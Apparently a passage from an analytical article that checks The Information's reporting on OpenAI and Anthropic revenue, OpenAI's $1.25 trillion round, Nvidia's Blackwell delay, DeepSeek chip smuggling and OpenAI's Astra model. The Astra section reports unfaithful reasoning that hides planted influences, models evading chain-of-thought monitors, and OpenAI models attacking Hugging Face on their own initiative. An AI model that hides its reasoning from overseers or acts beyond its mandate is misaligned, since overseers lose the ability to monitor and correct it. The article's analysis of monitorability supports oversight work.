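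The Information reported that Anthropic had made $517 billion of computing deals over 11 months. This was much closer to the figure in Anthropic's prospectus, which lists $518 billion in future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations. But the reporters could have worked from the prospectus, so the match may not be much of a test of their accuracy.

### The missing $20 billion

In autumn 2026 several newsrooms published a $70 billion revenue figure for OpenAI that was too high by OpenAI's own way of counting. Axios, rather than The Information, published it first, on September 29, in Mills' *Scoop* (2026), which cited sources familiar with OpenAI's finances. The Financial Times reported on October 8 that annualized revenue had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September, and Axios corrected its report the same day.

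OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue from sales through partners differently, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI service through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. Anthropic pays its partners about 16 percent, according to an analysis by Reuters, so it would record $84 in this example if it counted only what it kept.

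About half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through partners. If that was still true in July 2026, when its annualized revenue was $65 billion, counting only its own share of partner sales would have reduced that figure by 8 percent, to about $60 billion. The reduction is within the 6 to 10 percent range given by a source in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), which also drew on The Information's reporting about the two ways of counting revenue. OpenAI was then on track to exceed $40 billion, so Anthropic was well ahead by either method.

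Axios' sources said the $70 billion figure was an attempt to apply the same adjustment to OpenAI's $50 billion, for investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. A 16 percent commission can't explain the $20 billion difference, because it would imply $125 billion of partner sales. The adjustment could work if a partner kept all the revenue. Since about April, OpenAI has received nothing when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to cloud customers, so those sales could be added in full. But Microsoft would need to be selling them at a rate of around $20 billion a year.

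*OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) describes a different explanation from The Information, that one investor had made the estimate after Friar said annualized revenue had grown 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September. The investor may have added the 70 percent to a mid-August figure. Bloomberg and The Information had both reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by then, and adding 70 percent to $41 billion gives $70 billion. But the 70 percent was growth since June, and much of it had already happened by August. Working backward from $50 billion gives about $29 billion for the end of June, which fits OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion far better than $41 billion does.

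That's a guess about what the investor did. Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the $70 billion figure to investors at a separate event. A source told CNN that the figure didn't come from OpenAI, and nobody has settled the matter publicly.

The Information's August figure of $40 billion was probably a little high. By the same rough arithmetic, steady growth from $29 billion to $50 billion would put OpenAI at about $38 billion in mid-August. A person with knowledge of the figure later told The Information that the $40 billion included income from Microsoft's cloud sales, which had stopped months earlier. This income had always been fairly small. In June 2024, The Information put it at 5 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

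OpenAI then told investors to expect $70 billion in annualized revenue by the end of December. At the end of November the figure was about $50 billion, and OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Annualized revenue would need to grow by about 40 percent in a month to meet the forecast.

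### The $1.2 trillion round

In mid-September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* told subscribers that "we and others" had reported early investor talks about a private round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. The Financial Times reported the talks first, on September 15, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, about twice its previous valuation of $730 billion.

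The investors' number was much closer. OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, then lowered the valuation in October to $1.25 trillion, 4 percent above the figure in the early reports. AI stocks were falling, and some investors reduced their commitments. At the end of the month, OpenAI cut its fundraising target to about $20 billion.

By November 7, OpenAI had raised $11 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A few days later, CNBC put the total at $15 billion, half of what OpenAI had originally wanted. The valuation under discussion in the September reports held up, but those reports did not indicate how many investors would accept it.

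### The Blackwell delay

In early August 2024 The Information reported that Nvidia's next generation of AI chips, Blackwell, would be at least three months late because of a design flaw. It said large shipments weren't expected until the first quarter of 2025. Nvidia replied that production was on track to increase in the second half of 2024.

Both statements were partly right. In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that shipments would ramp up in the company's third quarter, which ended in October. At the end of August, Nvidia moved the ramp to its fourth quarter, which ran from November to January, and disclosed that it had changed the chip's mask, the template for printing its circuits, so that more of the finished chips would work. The ramp had slipped by about three months, as reported, but the new quarter still fell partly within the second half of the year.

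In October Huang acknowledged the design flaw and said Nvidia was fully responsible for it. Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell products in the quarter that ended in late January 2025. So the reporters were right about the flaw and roughly right about the length of the delay, but large shipments began somewhat earlier than their sources expected.

### DeepSeek and the smuggled chips

The most serious accusation among these stories is also the hardest to check. On December 10, 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with several thousand Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. According to its sources, smugglers first installed the chips in data centers in countries where they were legal, then took the equipment apart after it passed inspection and shipped it to China in pieces.

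Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centers and called the idea "farfetched", though it promised to follow up any tips. Nvidia didn't show that DeepSeek had got its computing power in some other way.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. This supports the story, but the official was anonymous, wouldn't explain how the government knew, and might have relied on some of the same information as The Information's sources.

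Huang has since changed his position. He told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Two days earlier he had spent more than 11 hours answering questions from House lawmakers behind closed doors. He maintains that Nvidia complied with the export rules and didn't know about the smuggling, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

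Smuggling no longer seems farfetched. But the hearings have centered on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought from Nvidia, and evidence that somebody smuggled chips isn't evidence that DeepSeek received them. Chinese developers can also use advanced American chips without moving any hardware to China. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that they have been remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Proof that DeepSeek trained on Blackwell chips therefore wouldn't be enough to confirm The Information's story, but shipping records or serial numbers from a Chinese data center would be.

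Lessin's claim that her reporters "were the first to report about DeepSeek" is probably false if taken literally. In May 2023 Waves, a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, interviewed Liang Wenfeng about the AI lab that his hedge fund was setting up, which became DeepSeek that July. The Information may still have been the first English-language outlet to take the company seriously, but Lessin would need a dated article to show it, and Roush gives no article or date for the scoop.

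### Which claims lasted

The reports that held up best, on the flaw in Blackwell, OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 and the price investors were offering, described things that had already happened or were under discussion at the time. Stargate's funding and the size of OpenAI's round changed because the companies changed their plans, and the AGI clause was renegotiated until little of it remained. The smuggling story and the exact role of the $100 billion profit test are still unproven.

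The difference is partly due to which companies had to disclose the facts afterward. Nvidia has to tell its shareholders about a production problem that affects its sales, and Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it could sell shares to the public. DeepSeek is a private company in China and won't list any smuggled chips in a comparable filing.

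## The 2026 report on OpenAI's Astra model and the dismissals over leaks

OpenAI is a private company too, but it publishes safety tests when it releases a major model. It published the tests for Astra two days after The Information reported that the model would be harder to monitor, so outsiders could then begin checking that story.

### Recurrent depth

On September 1, 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique that had improved Astra's performance would also make it and models like it reveal less of their "thinking". According to Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), the article cited an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development" and identified the technique as recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer.

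A language model is a stack of layers. It runs through the whole stack once to write each token (a word or a piece of one), then reads the new token along with everything before it and starts again from the bottom. A single pass can't solve a hard problem, so a reasoning model writes intermediate results into its chain of thought and reads them back. A person or another program can search that text for signs of deception or rule-breaking.

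Recurrent depth makes each pass through the model longer. A block of layers feeds its output back into its own input and runs again, perhaps several times, before the result goes to the layers above. The model doesn't output any of the intermediate results as text.

Suppose a network has L layers and runs a block of k of them r times. The other L − k layers run once each and the block adds k × r, so each step passes through L + k(r − 1) layers. For example, a hypothetical 100-layer network that runs a block of 50 layers three times passes through 100 + 50 × 2 = 200 layers per step, but only has to store 100. This is commercially attractive because a smaller, cheaper model can do some of the work of a deeper one. But the network in this example can also do twice as much consecutive work before it writes anything that a monitor can read.

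Some safety researchers have long feared that developers would go much further and build models that reason mostly in internal numbers, which they call "neuralese". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that Astra was far from this. He wrote that the depth of its computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4."

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's number of layers. If it were 100, Astra could pass through at most 200 per step, as in the example above. For a problem that needed 20,000 layers of consecutive work, GPT-4 would then have to write at least 200 tokens and Astra at least 100.

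Pachocki's reply is a reason to doubt that Astra does all its reasoning in private, but it doesn't settle the question. Depth is a count of layers, and a larger or better-trained model can do more with the same number of them. Pachocki also did not deny that Astra used recurrence. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, other OpenAI researchers defended the model by saying that the company had limited its use of looped transformers, which comes close to confirming The Information's report. Outsiders have remained cautious, and on December 5 draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

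### The alarm

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded with expletives. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was right, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines".

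Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless". He cited an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra's reasoning than about the precedent, because competitors could copy the technique and loop more layers more often. Pachocki's factor of two doesn't resolve this concern, because OpenAI chose that limit for one model and could change it later, and other companies don't have to follow it.

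Pachocki and several colleagues complained that The Information had caused undue alarm among safety researchers. Pachocki did expect chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and promised to share more about Astra's design later.

The two sides had agreed as recently as 2025, when Pachocki, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper that described monitoring as imperfect but promising and recommended more research on it. The paper also called for developers to evaluate their models' monitorability and report the results. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers file these results with the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

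### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, dated September 3, 2026, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In March of that year, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

The main tests compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model performs a task, and then a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. For example, the testers may plant a hint in the task and ask the monitor whether it influenced the first model's answer. The score depends on how often the monitor detects the behavior when it is present and how often it correctly reports that the behavior is absent, so a monitor that always reports the behavior scores badly.

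OpenAI ran the tests with three kinds of monitor. Monitors given only the chain of thought and monitors given everything, including the model's actions, both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors given only actions and final answers did better on Astra, but this was the weakest kind of monitoring.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote at greater length, the gap mostly closed, except in a few tests. On some health questions, information that the testers had planted shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of that information.

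Astra can also do much more than Sol without writing any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this with math problems, rated roughly by how long they take people to solve. Astra's limit was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Sol, a nearly ninefold increase in one generation. A cap on depth is therefore only modestly reassuring, because monitors need to know how much a model can do before it writes anything, and the number of layers is a crude guide to that.

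These results are hard to reconcile with the complaint about undue alarm. The Information mainly claimed that Astra would reveal less of its thinking, and OpenAI found the same in its own tests. Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote on X that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that monitoring had "no good substitute now", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. His colleague Micah Carroll called for shared limits on monitorability to avoid "races to the bottom".

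The more extreme reading of the report doesn't fit the tests either. Monitors that could read Astra's chain of thought still did substantially better than monitors that couldn't, so the notes clearly contain real information about what the model is doing. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. (This is only partly comforting, since the less a model reveals, the harder it is to be sure that good behavior in a test will carry over to real use.)

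### Did recurrent depth cause it?

OpenAI hasn't attributed the decline in monitorability to recurrent depth, but it hasn't fully ruled it out. OpenAI says in the system card that it is confident architectural changes don't account for Astra's greater ability to control what appears in its chain of thought. The Stack made a much broader claim, reporting that OpenAI was confident architecture hadn't caused the drop in monitorability as a whole.

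The distinction matters because the other big change was in what Astra can do without a chain of thought, where extra depth should help. According to the card, the two changes are correlated.

On September 6, in the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He attributed this to better pretraining and to models' growing ability to reason about their own reasoning and manipulate it. He did not list recurrent depth as a reason.

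The remaining reason is that it's getting harder for OpenAI to keep a model's chain of thought free of supervision. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there, because a model that learns to write acceptable thoughts may just be learning to leave out the unacceptable ones. But models now reason while they talk to people, use tools and work with other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions.

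Two months later OpenAI gave a fuller answer that partly supports The Information's reporting. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two rough indicators of monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the one it writes. Better text prediction after pretraining and "some architectural changes" both improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

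Pachocki was right that monitoring would get harder even without recurrent depth, but architecture can also contribute, as The Information said. How much it contributed in Astra is still unknown. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare two versions of the model that differ only in whether they loop their layers, and it hasn't published such a comparison.

The trend has continued with Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, reports that the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz added that monitors that also see a model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage, "For now." In September OpenAI had promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways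 to show that a model's good behavior would carry over to new situations. It didn't say what the limit was, so outsiders can't tell how close GPT-6.2 came to it.

### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI later dismissed Korbak and two other researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all of whom had co-written the 2025 position paper. Korbak was still at OpenAI when he posted his worries in September, and by November 10 the company's monitorability study listed his contribution as "Work done while at OpenAI".

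The three researchers published an open letter, and The Wall Street Journal reported on phone checks. Greenblatt, who doesn't work at OpenAI, denied helping The Information with its story.

The dismissals came after the Astra report, but this doesn't show that any of the three was its source. An employer can dismiss someone for breaking a confidentiality rule without establishing that the person gave a particular fact to a particular reporter. Evidence that an employee was in touch with an outsider wouldn't show what they discussed or whether any of it reached The Information. Korbak's public worries aren't evidence of a leak either, because Carroll and Pachocki said much the same in public, and by then the system card had already disclosed the decline.

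### The 2024 dismissals

Two years earlier, in April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. They cited one person with knowledge of the situation. The firings followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's summary, but the reporters couldn't find out what information the two had allegedly leaked.

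Aschenbrenner gave his own account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a sensitive detail. When he asked what had been confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He believed the real reason for his dismissal was an earlier memo he had sent to members of the board, in which he called the company's security inadequate. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his dismissal.

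Aschenbrenner said that he gave a document to fellow researchers for comment, that this was normal at OpenAI at the time, and that no reporter was involved. If this is right, he didn't leak in the sense that most readers would take from the headline. The Information's use of "allegedly" was therefore important, and so was its admission that it didn't know what the men had leaked. But Aschenbrenner is an interested party, and Izmailov's case may have been quite different.

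Many more safety researchers then left by choice. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the safety team that Aschenbrenner had belonged to, resigned in May. Leike said that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that William Saunders and Kokotajlo had left before May. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left in the months leading up to August.

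The April firings probably explain little of this. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that his concerns about OpenAI's culture began before the November 2023 board crisis, which made them worse. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what they could publish. Researchers who can't publish their concerns have more reason to leak them, though Kokotajlo didn't make that argument.

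OpenAI reorganized again in August 2026, weeks before the Astra report. It broke up its Preparedness team, which had planned for catastrophic risks, and spread the team's duties among other groups, according to the Israeli site CTech, which cited the Financial Times. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said this would integrate safety more deeply with research. That may be true, but it meant OpenAI was asking outsiders to trust its judgment about Astra just after dissolving that team.

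### For and against such leaks

The best argument for leaks like this one is that without them, the developer alone decides what the public learns about a risk and when. AI companies know far more about their unreleased models than governments or independent researchers do, and they have commercial reasons to stay quiet about a technique that saves money and weakens oversight. A report published before a model's release lets outsiders object while the company can still change its plans.

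The Astra report had some of this effect. It led Pachocki to give a figure for the model's depth and promise more detail. It also started an argument about whether developers should use recurrent depth at all, which matters more if the danger is the precedent.

But OpenAI was about to disclose the most important fact, the decline in monitorability, anyway. It published that finding two days later with measurements that no anonymous source could have matched, and it can hardly have run all those tests in two days. The leak mainly added the name of the technique, recurrent depth, since the card's discussion of causes mentions "architectural changes" without naming it.

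The name is also what a competitor would most like to know. OpenAI didn't invent recurrent depth, but other labs could learn from the report that it had worked in a leading model and was worth trying. The report itself may therefore have encouraged rivals to copy the technique. Mowshowitz made a related point on September 7, saying that the leak had briefly made the situation look even more alarming than it was, and that Pachocki had hurried to correct misunderstandings that could have set off a race to the bottom on monitorability. If other labs had believed that OpenAI had already given up on readable reasoning, they would have had less reason to preserve their own.

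Security is also a legitimate reason for a company to restrict what its employees disclose. OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. A company with such a model can't easily make an exception for disclosures that an employee considers to be in the public interest. Aschenbrenner himself had complained that OpenAI's secrets were too easy to steal.

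The most lasting harm may be inside the company. After a leak, managers tend to let fewer people see sensitive plans, and safety researchers are easy to leave out because the product can often ship without them. They may then learn about a risky design too late to argue against it. Dismissals can also make people who never speak to reporters reluctant to show a draft to an outside colleague, something Aschenbrenner says he did.

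A middle course would be to require developers to tell a regulator, in confidence and before release, about changes that could weaken monitoring. The European filing partly does this. Such a rule would protect trade secrets better than a news story does, but the company would still write the filing, and an employee who thought it left something out would still have to choose between staying silent and leaking.
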